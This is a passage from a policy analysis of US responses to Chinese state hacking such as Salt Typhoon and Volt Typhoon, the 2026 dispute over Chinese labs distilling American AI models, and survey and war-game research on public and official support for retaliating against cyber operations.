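Estimates of the scale grew as the investigation went on. By January 2025 officials had counted at least nine American telecoms firms among the victims, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Sanctions Chinese Entities for Telecoms, Treasury Hacks*. Digital Watch's *FBI says China’s Salt Typhoon breached millions of Americans’ data* later put the total at about 200 American organisations, with more than 100 current and former officials among the targets. Defense One reported that the FBI had warned at least 600 organisations that the hackers were interested in them, but that figure is not a count of confirmed break-ins. The campaign reached about 80 countries and had been running since at least 2019, so it went undiscovered for about five years.

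The hackers got in through known weaknesses, some dating from 2018, and many telecoms companies had never installed the available fixes. Gallagher (2026), in *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack*, reports that the government had been warned four years earlier that weak security in the networks had created a "perilous" situation.

### Why this was mostly traditional espionage

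American officials have not publicly accused China of giving the phone data to Chinese companies. Call records, politicians' conversations and wiretap requests are what an intelligence service wants, and the 2015 pledge against commercial theft does not cover them. Leiserson (2025), in *Congressional Oversight on Salt Typhoon*, quotes a description of the campaign as "one of the greatest intelligence operations ever conducted against the United States".

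The FBI's Brett Leatherman argued that the Salt Typhoon campaign was more than ordinary spying. TechRepublic's *Salt Typhoon Cyber Spies Breached 80+ Nations, FBI Warns* quotes him as saying that such broad and indiscriminate targeting went "well outside the norms of cyberspace operations". He has a point about the scale, since most people whose records the hackers took were of no intelligence interest. But no agreement limits how many people a state may spy on, and the National Security Agency (NSA) collected Americans' call records in bulk until 2015.

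### Sanctions, a reward and an advisory

The Biden administration responded on 17 January 2025, three days before it left office. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Company Associated with Salt Typhoon* (2025) announced sanctions on Sichuan Juxinhe, a cybersecurity company that the department said was directly involved in the telecoms intrusions and had strong ties to the MSS. The sanctions came about three and a half months after the first press reports, which was quick compared with earlier cases. But they only froze the company's American property, and a hacking contractor in Sichuan may not have any.

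The Treasury also sanctioned Yin Kecheng, a Shanghai hacker it described as affiliated with the MSS, over a different intrusion. In late 2024 hackers had used a stolen key from BeyondTrust, a supplier of remote-support software, to get into the Treasury's computers. Bloomberg Law reports that they opened thousands of files on hundreds of machines, including those of Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen and other officials. Prosecutors charged Yin in March 2025, under Trump, with hacking dating back to 2013.

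The sanctions announcement also advertised a reward of up to $10 million for information about people who hack American critical infrastructure for a foreign government. The offer was not specific to Salt Typhoon, though the FBI pointed to it in April 2025 when asking the public for information about the group.

On 27 August 2025 the NSA (2025) and partner agencies from 12 other countries published a joint advisory about hackers whose activity overlapped with Salt Typhoon's. The agencies named Sichuan Juxinhe and two other Chinese companies as suppliers to the MSS and the PLA. German, Italian, Polish and Spanish intelligence services signed the advisory, which was a firmer commitment than the EU and NATO statements of 2021. It threatened no penalties. It was mainly useful as a practical guide to finding the hackers, and it recommended learning the full extent of their access before doing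 anything they might notice. A telecoms security expert told Defense One that some network operators had been struggling to remove the hackers for a year or more.

Axios' *How China is shackling Trump's cyber agenda* (December 2025) claimed that the Trump administration had not publicly responded to any of China's recent attacks on government agencies. This overlooks the advisory and the charges against Yin. The claim is fairer if only measures that hurt the Chinese state count as responses.

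### The telecoms security rule

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) tried to make the phone companies harder to hack. On 15 January 2025 it ruled that the 1994 wiretap law also obliged them to protect their networks against unlawful interception. It said they were unlikely to meet that duty without basic precautions, such as changing default passwords and requiring a second proof of identity at login. It also proposed requiring a much wider range of communications companies to write and follow security plans.

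Trump's appointees reversed this ruling on 20 November 2025. The FCC's *Protecting the Nation's Communications Systems From Cybersecurity Threats* (2025) argues that the ruling was unlawful because it extended a duty covering one part of a carrier's network to all of it. The commission also thought voluntary cooperation worked better, and said carriers had agreed to install fixes faster, review who had access to their systems and share more information.

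Commissioner Anna M. Gomez dissented, saying that "handshake agreements without teeth" would not stop state hackers (*Statement of Commissioner Anna M. Gomez*, 2025). The commission may have been right about the 1994 law, but Gomez had the better argument about incentives, because the carriers had been free to install the fixes for years and many had not.

The voluntary promises are also hard for outsiders to check. Broadband Breakfast's *Cantwell Says AT&T, Verizon Blocked Salt Typhoon Inquiry* (2026) reports that Senator Maria Cantwell spent months asking AT&T and Verizon for evidence that their networks were secure. The carriers cited reviews by Mandiant, but she said they refused to hand the reviews over and stopped Mandiant from releasing them. AI developers could likewise promise to protect their model weights and then keep the security reviews private.

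### The shelved sanctions on the MSS

The Financial Times reported on 3 December 2025 that Washington had halted plans to sanction the MSS itself over Salt Typhoon. Sanctioning the ministry would have been a significant escalation, since the earlier sanctions had targeted contractors and individual hackers. There was a precedent, though, as the United States had sanctioned two Russian intelligence services in 2016 under the same executive order.

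The report is probably accurate, though nobody in the administration has confirmed it on the record. It relied on several unnamed officials and other people familiar with the matter. Reuters could not immediately verify it, according to NDTV's *US Halted Plans To Sanction Chinese Spy Agency To Maintain Trade Truce* (2025). The Treasury declined to comment to Axios. An unnamed American official did not deny the report, but told Axios that the administration wanted good trade relations "without compromising on our national and economic security".

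The best corroboration came two months later, when Alper (2026) reported in *Trump pauses China tech curbs ahead of Xi summit* that the administration had also shelved a ban on China Telecom's American operations and restrictions on Chinese equipment for data centres. Her sources linked these decisions to the same truce, which Trump and Xi had reached in October 2025. Under it, Washington dropped a threat of 100% tariffs, and China delayed export controls on rare earths, which American manufacturers need. Two sources said that after the truce, leaders at the Commerce Department told staff who handle foreign technology threats to "focus on Iran and Russia". The department said it was still actively using its powers.

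More intrusions came to light after the truce. *US Congress email breach linked to China's 'Salt Typhoon' spy campaign* (Singh, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that hackers had entered email systems used by staff of four House committees, including the one on China. Investigators detected the breach in December 2025, the same month the sanctions plan became public. It was unclear whether the hackers had fully accessed the emails, according to ITPro's *Salt Typhoon attack on US congressional email system*. The Chinese embassy called the accusations unfounded.

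In August 2026 a bipartisan House investigation found that three Chinese state-owned carriers still had equipment, data-centre space and network links in the United States despite earlier federal crackdowns. One of their networks had appeared in routes to Salt Typhoon's servers, according to *Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Chinese experts quoted in *US Congress ‘Salt Typhoon’ report politicizes cybersecurity, lacks technical evidence* (Chen, 2026) objected that the claims misunderstood how global communications work. Internet traffic does pass through many companies' networks without their knowing its purpose, so the route alone does not show that the carrier helped the hackers. The route is still a reason to question the delay in restricting Chinese carriers.

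### Volt Typhoon and the removal of malware

Some demands for retaliation treat Salt Typhoon and another Chinese group, Volt Typhoon, as one problem. Volt Typhoon broke into the networks of American infrastructure companies, mostly using tools already installed there to leave few traces. American intelligence agencies judged that these networks offered little worth spying on and that the group was preparing to disrupt them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Salt Typhoon Hacks of Telecommunications Companies and Federal Response Implications* (2025). The Wall Street Journal later reported that, at a meeting in Geneva in December 2024, Chinese officials had indirectly linked Volt Typhoon's intrusions to American support for Taiwan.

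The distinction also matters in law. A state could treat cutting off water or electricity as a use of force, because it could cause deaths, but not the copying of phone records or model weights. A theft of weights would therefore resemble Salt Typhoon more than Volt Typhoon, at least until someone used the stolen model in an attack.

The FBI obtained court warrants to remove malware that Volt Typhoon and two other Chinese groups had put on other people's computers, a step that falls between an indictment and a cyberattack. It had done the same after the Microsoft Exchange hack.

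| Announced | Hackers | Infected devices | What the FBI did |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | Volt Typhoon | Hundreds of ageing office and home routers in the United States | Deleted the malware and cut the routers' connection to the hackers |
| September 2024 | Flax Typhoon | More than 200,000 routers, cameras and other devices in the United States and abroad | Took over the hackers' control system and sent commands that disabled the malware |
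| January 2025 | Mustang Panda | About 4,200 American computers | Triggered the malware's own self-delete command, using a method French police had developed |

These operations disrupted the hackers more than an indictment does, because they took away equipment the hackers were using. Flax Typhoon's operators tried to fight back by flooding the FBI's systems with traffic. But the benefits can be short-lived. Restarting a cleaned router undid some of the FBI's protection against Volt Typhoon, and by November 2024 security researchers reported that the group was rebuilding its network. The approach also works better against malware on many neglected devices than against a single stolen file.

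### Who wanted to strike back

In December 2024 Mike Waltz, Trump's choice for national security adviser, told CBS that the United States should go on the offensive and impose harsher consequences on those who spied on it and stole its data. He also mentioned Volt Typhoon. Alexei Bulazel, the senior cyber official on Trump's National Security Council, said in the spring of 2025 that he wanted to remove the stigma around offensive operations.

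Neither man publicly said what the United States would attack. If retaliation meant breaking into Chinese telephone networks, it would probably add little to what American spies already do. Disrupting the hackers' computers would be more of a punishment. The US military did something similar during the 2018 midterm elections, when it cut off internet access at a Russian company that ran online influence campaigns. That disrupted the company's work temporarily but did not put it out of business.

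Others wanted private companies to join in. In August 2025 Representative David Schweikert introduced a bill aimed at scammers rather than the MSS. It would let the President license private operators to act against foreign cybercriminals, as governments once licensed privateers at sea.

### What the 2026 cyber strategy adopted

The White House published its cyber strategy on 6 March 2026. In it, the White House promises to "deploy the full suite of U.S. government defensive and offensive cyber operations" to weaken adversaries and increase the consequences they face for aggression, according to *Trump calls for more aggressive responses to cyberattacks in long-awaited cyber strategy* (2026). The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) quotes a further promise to act in a sustained way instead of through "partial measures and ambiguous strategies".

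Waltz and Bulazel's side therefore got the language it wanted, but no commitment to retaliate for any particular act. Neither the seven-page strategy nor the executive order released with it mentions China or Russia directly, and the order is about criminal groups. Skadden's *Trump Administration Releases Cyber Strategy* (2026) describes the strategy as a statement of intent, and the Congressional Research Service's *The Trump Administration's Cyber Strategy* (2026) finds that each of its six priorities mirrors earlier government policy.

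The part about companies may be more novel. According to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Cyber Strategy Zeroes in on Offensive Cyber, AI Race* (2026), the administration wants to give private firms incentives to identify and disrupt adversaries' networks. Skadden expects this would probably require changes in the law. Today, an AI company that broke into a Chinese server to delete its stolen weights would risk prosecution under the same computer-fraud law prosecutors use against Chinese hackers.

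### The objections to retaliation

Critics of retaliation point out that the United States spies in much the same way. Documents Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 indicated that the NSA had targeted the German chancellor's phone and broken into the Chinese telecoms company Huawei. In October 2025 China accused the NSA of hacking the centre that keeps its national standard time. Trump seems to accept this argument. When a Fox News interviewer brought up China's hacking of American telecoms in June 2025, he answered that the United States does such things to China too.

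This weakens the moral case for retaliation more than the practical one. A government can try to deter an adversary's spying without claiming that it doesn't spy itself, as governments do when they expel each other's spies. But it would be hard to persuade allies that Salt Typhoon justified a cyberattack if they knew the NSA ran similar operations.

The more practical objection is that American networks are badly exposed. If the United States disrupted the MSS's computers, China could retaliate through the infrastructure that Volt Typhoon had entered. Some of those networks belong to small local utilities with few security staff. Washington would need some confidence that it could withstand retaliation before starting an exchange of attacks.

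The administration had meanwhile weakened its own defences. Axios reports that CISA lost more than a third of its staff in 2025, though by December it was planning to hire again. In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of the Cyber Safety Review Board, which had been due to examine the Salt Typhoon hacks. BISI's *Trump's Cyber Strategy* warns that the staff losses and a delay to rules on reporting cyber incidents could weaken basic protection while the strategy encourages offensive planning.

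The milder measures have not stopped the intrusions, as advocates of retaliation can argue, but Washington never tried the strongest of them, sanctions on the MSS itself. The telecoms companies had also left known flaws unfixed for years, so better defence might have prevented much of the damage without threatening China.

### Escalation during a trade truce

The United States is not publicly known to have retaliated in kind for Salt Typhoon, even though the intrusion was enormous, the President was among its targets, and his advisers had promised to be tougher than their predecessors. This counts against the idea that a serious enough theft leads more or less automatically to a cyberattack in response.

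The response to Salt Typhoon is weaker evidence that Washington would never escalate, since any American operations against the MSS could be secret. Officials had also reportedly prepared the sanctions on the MSS before the truce stopped them, so a theft when relations were worse might have brought a harsher response. The truce still held in late November 2026, when China extended a pause on export curbs for three critical minerals, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026).

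The truce did not block every penalty. In October 2026, while it was in force, the State Department imposed its sanctions over Linwei Ding's theft from Google. The administration was evidently willing to punish a defunct start-up and an investment firm while it was reportedly sparing the MSS. If a frontier model were stolen during a similar truce, the United States would be more likely to punish a private lab that received the weights than the agency that took them.

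## The 2026 response to Chinese copying of American AI models

The 2026 dispute over distillation partly tested that prediction. American developers accused private Chinese labs, by name, of training their models on the outputs of American ones. The trade truce was in force throughout. The dispute is the closest observed case to a theft of frontier AI, though the labs took outputs rather than weights. Officials began issuing warnings within two months of the first detailed accusation, but as of early December there is no public sign that they have punished any company for distillation. The toughest new measure affecting the accused labs, a November rule on renting American chips abroad, covers all Chinese companies, whether or not they copied American models.

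### What the companies counted

Anthropic made the first detailed accusation on 23 February, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). It said DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. According to Just Security, OpenAI told the House select committee on China the same month that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions and were harvesting its models' outputs.

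In a letter to Senators Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren on 10 June, Anthropic attributed another 28.8 million exchanges to operators linked to Alibaba's AI lab, Qwen. eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* reports that the operators used almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. That is about 640,000 exchanges a day. In September Anthropic reported nearly 200 million exchanges linked to suspected Chinese campaigns and attributed 151 million of them to Alibaba.

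These figures come from a company's records of its own customers, and outsiders cannot check them. They do not show how many of the answers a lab used in training, or how much its model improved. Some of the growth may reflect better detection, a problem that also affects FireEye's counts of intrusions. Attribution is difficult because the labs allegedly worked through middlemen who supply false accounts. A middleman may also serve ordinary Chinese customers who just want to use Claude, and the total could include their requests.

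The companies also have a commercial reason to complain, since Chinese labs sell competing models at much lower prices. Even so, tens of thousands of false accounts are hard to explain as a misunderstanding. The White House says the government has its own information about the campaigns but has not published it.

### Washington's warnings

| Date in 2026 | Who acted | What they did |
|---|---|---|
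| 22 April | House Foreign Affairs Committee | Advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act |
| 23 April | White House science office | Issued memorandum NSTM-4 on distillation |
| 24 April | State Department | Reportedly told diplomats to warn other governments, and sent Beijing a formal message |
| July | American officials | Raised the copying with Chinese regulators in Chengdu |
| 22 July | White House | Accused Moonshot by name and threatened sanctions |
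| 8 September | FBI, NSA and CISA | Published a joint advisory |

Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, signed the memorandum, which refers to "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" by foreign entities based mainly in China. It commits the government to share information with AI companies, help them coordinate, and develop good defensive practice with them. Its only promise on penalties is to "explore a range of measures", which is much weaker than the crackdown in the headline of the Associated Press article *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese firms 'exploiting' U.S. AI models* (2026).

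Three months later, officials became more specific. *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable* (Johnson, 2026) reports that a top White House official accused Moonshot of covertly distilling Fable to build its new Kimi K3. Anthropic had named Moonshot five months earlier, in February. The September advisory came from the agencies that had warned about Salt Typhoon. That month, the US government also publicly accused DeepSeek and other labs.

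The early warnings had little visible effect. If Anthropic's attribution is right, Alibaba's operators began their campaign on the day the House committee acted and continued it for six weeks after the White House memorandum.

### What became of the bill

Representative Bill Huizenga's bill would give the government 180 days to identify the companies that extract capabilities from American models and the suppliers of false accounts. It would put the attackers on a public list. A committee of departments would then vote on adding them to the Entity List, and the President could freeze their property under emergency economic powers. The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms* called the bill Congress's first significant step on the problem.

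The President can choose whether to impose the property freeze. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* defends this discretion, arguing that a President can offer to hold back a penalty in exchange for a change in behaviour. That makes sense if Beijing or the labs believe the penalty will eventually come. But a President can also use the discretion to protect a trade deal, as the administration reportedly did when it shelved sanctions on the MSS.

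The bill does not appear to have become law. Just Security wrote that Congress might attach it to the annual defence bill, but it would still have had to pass both chambers. In mid-November, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) was still urging Congress to pass it. If it has not passed by the time the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

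MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards* reports that Representatives Pat Harrigan and George Whitesides introduced a second, milder House bill on 22 October, eight months after Anthropic's first accusation. Legislators still had no agreed definition of distillation attacks, so the bill would have the government's standards agency work with industry on one, as well as on voluntary standards for detecting and preventing the attacks.

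### Penalties for other reasons

Several of the accused companies face American restrictions, but not as punishment for distillation. Zhipu, also known as Z.AI, has been on the Entity List since January 2025, before the 2026 accusations. The Pentagon put Alibaba on a list of companies that it says support China's military, though a federal judge blocked some of the resulting restrictions in October. The October sanctions on MiraclePlus and Zhisuan concerned Linwei Ding's theft of documents from Google.

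On 23 November the Commerce Department blacklisted Apex Enterprise Solutions, Alibaba's subsidiary in Singapore, according to The Business Times' *US blacklists Alibaba-owned company in setback to AI ambitions*. Officials cited a risk that Apex and six other Southeast Asian companies would divert advanced chips to unauthorised users. This most recent case looks closest to a penalty for copying, but officials did not give copying as the reason.

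Osmonbekov (2026) wrote in June that export controls did not cover unauthorised distillation at scale. That was accurate at the time, but officials could still have tried to blacklist Moonshot or DeepSeek without a new law, as they had done with Fujian Jinhua. The House China committee wanted officials to consider doing so.

The trade truce is one likely reason they held back. Another is the potential harm to American companies, some of which have built products on Chinese models that anyone may download. Just Security warns that freezing a lab's property would raise hard questions for these companies, and that a listing alone would require American cloud companies to screen their customers more carefully. Blacklisting might also miss many of the developers who benefit from the copying. Once one lab publishes a model trained on Claude's answers, other Chinese developers can learn from it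 without opening an account with Anthropic.

### Whether distillation is theft

Officials also lacked a clear legal basis for calling distillation theft. Anthropic describes it as a widely used and legitimate training method, since developers distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. But it accuses the Chinese labs of using fraudulent accounts, breaking its terms of service and evading its restrictions on access from China. Breaking a contract is not usually a crime, and an American company would struggle to enforce its terms against a lab in China.

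Trade-secret law does not clearly cover copying a model from its answers. A company that sells those answers is not keeping them secret, and American law generally allows a buyer to study a product to work out how it was made. But federal law treats misrepresentation as an improper way to obtain a secret, and opening thousands of accounts under false names looks like misrepresentation. The developers have a stronger case over information they hide from customers. VOA reports that OpenAI disrupted an effort to extract "protected reasoning" from its models and linked part of that effort to people associated with Moonshot.

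Copyright may not help either, because American law requires a human author, so a model's answers may not belong to anyone. Johnson calls questions about who owns the data in AI systems fraught, and Fortune (2026) asked where theft ends and standard industry practice begins. Anthropic itself agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had copied from pirate libraries. The judge had held that training a model on books was fair use, but that building a library of pirated copies was not. A court that reasoned the same way about distillation might accept the training and object only to the false accounts.

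These doubts matter most for criminal charges and for sanctions under PAIPA, since both require a trade secret. They would matter much less for stolen weights, because developers keep weights secret and don't give them to customers. The law's uncertainty therefore explains part of U.S. officials' caution over distillation, and they would not have that reason to hesitate over stolen weights.

### The rule on overseas computing

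American rules already restricted exports of advanced chips to Chinese companies, but those companies could rent the same chips in data centres in other countries. The Commerce Department released a rule against this on 15 November, and it took effect four days later. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from using remote computing to get around existing controls. The announcement does not mention distillation. The rule also followed a scandal at Nvidia that raised fears about China's access to its chips and led to its chief executive, Jensen Huang, briefly losing his job.

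According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule requires a supplier to get a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or any other country under an American arms embargo. The limit is 12 million units of combined processing performance across the chips that serve these customers, equivalent to about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Chips at linked sites count together, so operators cannot avoid the limit by spreading the work across several sites. The rule also applies to chips that were already abroad when it took effect, if their owner starts using them for such customers.

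Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days to get a licence. In guidance on 1 December, the bureau confirmed that the deadline is 17 February 2027 and said it would consider each request individually. The rule also requires licences to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with exceptions for qualifying American companies.

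The rule may be open to challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau used to advise that providing computing power was a service its export rules did not cover. The bureau had also asked Congress for a law on remote access, apparently because it thought it needed one. According to the announcement, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed Commerce to issue it, which WilmerHale takes as a sign of disagreement inside the government.

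A less noticed part of the November rule formally removed an export-control category for certain AI model weights, which the Biden administration had created in January 2025. The Trump administration had already announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the regulation containing the category. The licence requirement would not have stopped hackers, but it might have given prosecutors another charge against an insider who sent weights abroad.

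One copy of the trillion-weight model in the earlier example needed thirteen chips with as much memory as an H100. After a theft, a Chinese company could therefore run more than fifty copies on rented chips without reaching the rule's limit of 750. That many chips would be plenty for a small team of hackers, but far too few to train a successor or serve a large public.

### What slowed Zhipu and Moonshot

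On 26 November Reuters reported that two of the accused labs were in difficulty. Zhipu had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, that month but had not done so, according to the report as published in The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). A person familiar with the matter partly blamed increasingly effective safeguards against distillation. The person said Zhipu had hoped to finish by the end of the year, but that the new rule could delay the release to the first quarter of 2027 or later.

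Moonshot has released a major model about every six months, with Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 that July. Boursorama's *EN EXCLUSIVITÉ-Selon certaines sources, les restrictions américaines sur les puces électroniques*, a French version of the Reuters story, adds that K4 might not appear until about mid-2027. Moonshot rents computing power to train its models and prefers foreign providers. A person familiar with its operations said capacity in China could not make up for the loss of foreign providers. The company was looking for computing power in Europe and planned to approach Chinese chipmakers.

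The rule can hardly explain why GLM-5.5 was already behind schedule. It took effect less than two weeks before the end of the month in which Zhipu had planned to release the model, and existing providers still had until February to get licences. The American companies' defences could explain the delay, but so could the model's size. GLM-5.5 is about four times the size of the model behind Zhipu's previous release, and large new models often run late.

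Most of the rule's effects are still forecasts, but some companies reacted at once. Nvidia reportedly told partners to stop shipping servers to four Southeast Asian countries. Moonshot reportedly cancelled a $150 million contract for access to Nvidia chips in Indonesia, but it declined to comment and its reason is unclear.

The defences and the rule also affect different stages of development. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that distillation mostly helps with post-training, in which developers refine a model's performance on particular tasks. Blocking it therefore slows intermediate releases fairly soon. Limits on computing power matter more for pretraining, the huge training runs that give a flagship model its basic abilities. Paul Triolo, a consultant, expected the rule to affect Moonshot and Alibaba most because they rely more on overseas data centres. Zhipu and DeepSeek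 have been working with Huawei to train on Chinese chips. Chan thought the rule would widen the American lead at first but could eventually make Chinese developers less dependent on foreign supplies.

If the Reuters sources are right, the American companies' own defences have slowed the copying more than any of the government's warnings. But a determined lab may respond to defences at some companies by copying from others. One source said Moonshot turned to models from Google and Meta when it became harder to get training data from Anthropic and OpenAI.

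To prevent that, the developers would need to warn each other about false accounts as they find them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began sharing some information in the spring, but their lawyers worried that cooperation between competitors might break antitrust law. Just Security argues that officials could remove much of this worry by publishing guidance, as they did for cybersecurity in 2014. Such guidance would be cheaper than sanctions and would not put the truce at risk.

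All this is based on accounts from a few unnamed people, some of whom described plans that may change. Moonshot would release K4 in January if it kept to its usual schedule, so that month will offer a rough test.

### China's replies

Moonshot denied that K3's improvement came from distillation, telling the Chinese newspaper National Business Daily in July that it came from original changes to the model's architecture. The denial and the later report about Google's and Meta's models could both be true, because the data Moonshot extracted after July may have been for its next model. But if better defences have slowed the company down, distillation must have been of some use.

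Beijing said the same about Chinese AI in general when it responded to the October sanctions. Nobody outside the labs can yet say how much distillation contributed. Just Security, which favours penalties, concedes that the public record does not show how central distillation is to any one lab's work.

Chinese critics also object to how Washington chooses its targets. Alibaba said Apex had never diverted restricted chips and promised to use all legal avenues to clear its name. In Global Times' *Alibaba rejects US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary*, the industry analyst Ma Jihua argued that American restrictions increasingly rest on presumed risks instead of proven violations. He has a fair point about Apex, since Commerce did not specify a violation, though the Entity List is precautionary and does not require one.

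### The talks between Trump and Xi

Trump and Xi met in September and again in November. After the first meeting, Washington announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, according to Axios. Beijing called the dialogue the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. There is no public sign that either meeting produced a Chinese commitment on distillation or the theft of weights.

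Washington tightened its controls despite the talks. Commerce released the computing rule as Trump was heading to Asia and listed Apex about a week later. Both measures concerned chips in other countries, and neither accused a Chinese lab of theft. That may have made them easier to combine with a truce than sanctions on Moonshot would have been.

Washington also could not simply ask Beijing to honour the 2015 pledge, because the pledge does not require a government to stop private companies such as Moonshot and Alibaba. Opening an account under a false name may not even count as theft. Since the State Department's message in April, Beijing can no longer easily claim to be unaware of the accusations, but that awareness does not mean it supports the copying.

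## War games and survey experiments on answering cyber operations

The real cases so far differed in many ways at once, so it is hard to tell what caused each response. Washington's mild response to Salt Typhoon could reflect the trade truce, the fact that the hackers mostly took political intelligence, or the weakness of American networks. Researchers can separate such causes by studying responses to hypothetical attacks. In a survey experiment, they randomly give people different versions of a scenario and compare what each group wants the government to do. In a war game, players act as governments and decide how to respond. In most of this research, participants were reluctant to use force after a cyberattack. However, the studies mainly concern attacks that disrupt systems or kill people, and copying model weights does neither.

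### The method of attack and the damage it does

Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider tested whether Americans judge an attack by its method or by the harm it does. They published the full study in 2019 and summarised the experiment for the political-science site Good Authority. Almost 1,100 US citizens, recruited through Amazon's online labour market, each read about a cyberattack, an airstrike or a nuclear attack on critical American infrastructure. The researchers also varied the severity of the damage.

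In scenarios where the attack killed thousands of Americans, 42% of respondents supported answering a cyberattack with airstrikes, compared with 55% for a conventional attack and 62% for a nuclear one. The summary gives no margins of error, but if Kreps and Schneider split the sample evenly among three methods and two levels of damage, only about 180 people read each version. The 13-point gap between cyber and conventional attacks could then be anywhere from about 3 to 23 points, so it is probably real.

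Other experiments suggest that public support for retaliation depends heavily on whether an attack kills people. In *Assessing the public’s threshold for war over cybersecurity* (2017), Kreps and Das found much more support for retaliation when a cyberattack killed Americans. In *Cyber Terrorism and Public Support for Retaliation* (2021), Shandler, Gross and colleagues showed television news reports of cyber or conventional terrorism to 2,028 people in several countries. Only the lethal cyberattacks produced strong support for military strikes. In a separate study of foreign interference in elections, where nobody dies, Americans preferred restraint. These results suggest that the public would not demand force after a theft of model weights, at least until someone used the stolen model to hurt people.

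### Doubt about who did it

*Responding to Uncertainty* (Hedgecock and Sukin, 2023) argues that an attack's secrecy affects support for retaliation more than its method or the damage it does. The survey experiment varied whether the attack was cyber or physical, how much harm it did, how long attribution took and how certain the attribution was. Support for retaliation was high whatever the scale of the attack, which conflicts with the experiments on casualties. Support fell most when the attack was covert, meaning that the culprit was identified late or without certainty. This was true of physical attacks as well as cyber ones.

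Kreps and Schneider noted that a hacker is harder to identify than a country that launches an airstrike. People who read about a cyberattack may therefore have doubted that the government had the right culprit, which could explain part of the results.

A later experiment supports the point about certainty. For *Cyberattacks and public opinion*, Jardine, Porter and Shandler asked 2,025 Americans to choose between responses to incidents with varying features. Support for retaliation was lower when attribution was less certain, though the effect depended partly on who was suspected.

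A theft of model weights could easily be covert in both senses, since it might go unnoticed for months and Beijing would deny involvement. But the government can influence how certain the public feels about who was responsible. If an administration wanted to retaliate, it could publish its evidence and state its confidence, as the United States and its allies did over the Microsoft Exchange hack. It could also keep its finding private or call it tentative to protect a trade truce, and would then probably face less pressure to act.

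### Crises between nuclear-armed rivals

In *What Do We Know About Cyber Escalation?* (Atlantic Council, 2019), Benjamin Jensen and Brandon Valeriano asked people to manage a whole crisis instead of judging one attack. They surveyed 1,000 adults each in the United States, Russia and Israel. Respondents advised the fictional state of Green in a dispute with Purple. Both countries had nuclear weapons and a history of territorial disputes with each other. The researchers varied whether a cyber incident set off the crisis and whether respondents could choose cyber operations in response.

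Only 9.9% of Americans, 15.8% of Russians and 5.5% of Israelis wanted to escalate, and within each country the share differed by less than three percentage points across the four versions. This is weak evidence that the version had no effect, because only about 250 people in each country answered each one. A sample that small could easily miss a real difference of four or five points. Most of the study's statistically significant differences are between nationalities, which the researchers could not assign at random.

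Americans were more likely to recommend a show of military force when their list of options included no cyber operations. Jensen and Valeriano concluded that cyber operations can give states an "offramp", a way to respond without sending troops. The result suggests that some people see hacking as a substitute for a military threat, but not that hacking would make the other side back down. Jensen and Valeriano themselves call cyber options "weak instruments of coercion". The Atlantic Council's later essay *What do we know about cyber operations during militarized crises?* warned policymakers not to rely on offramps. It noted that two nuclear-armed rivals of similar strength have never used cyber operations against each other in a military crisis.

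Schneider also studied American war games held between 2011 and 2016. According to the Atlantic Council study, the government officials who played them were reluctant to escalate. They used offensive cyber operations only after conventional strikes had begun, and worried that hacking would raise the risk of nuclear war. Kreps and Schneider add that decision-makers in such games were more likely to ignore a cyberattack than to answer it with military force. Officials are better stand-ins for a president's advisers than survey respondents. But the games had no version in which only the type of attack changed, so they cannot show that officials held back because the attack was digital.

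*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) describes a more recent war game, in which 580 players faced a crisis that varied in whether hackers could reach the systems that control nuclear weapons. Players who knew their own systems were vulnerable did not rush to strike first, but those who trusted their ability to hack the enemy's systems tended to plan more aggressive attacks on its nuclear forces. If American officials became similarly confident in hacking tools built with AI, they might retaliate more readily than players did in the older games.

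Stolen information played a part in one game. The Monkey Cage's *Frankly, the United States is under attack* (2018) describes "Netwar", in which players represented a weak government, a paramilitary group, a multinational company or a network of hackers and activists. Opposition groups blackmailed the government by leaking sensitive information, while the government mostly used its own hackers against domestic opponents. In a related survey of 800 people, about 43% of responses limited escalation. A fight inside a corrupt state is very different from a dispute between Washington and Beijing, but a thief who has a model's weights could also make threats, such as threatening to publish them.

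### What West Point cadets chose

The clearest evidence of willingness to escalate comes from *Implausible Deniability and Escalation in the Gray Zone* (Sukin and Hedgecock 2026), a survey of 735 cadets at the US Military Academy, most of whom would soon be army officers. The cadets read about an attack in Somalia with twelve casualties, four of them American soldiers and eight Somali civilians, but were not told whether anyone had died. The attack was either armed or cyber, and the attacker was the Iranian army, insurgents sponsored by Iran, or insurgents with no named sponsor. Each cadet then chose a response from options ranging from doing nothing to a physical attack on a state.

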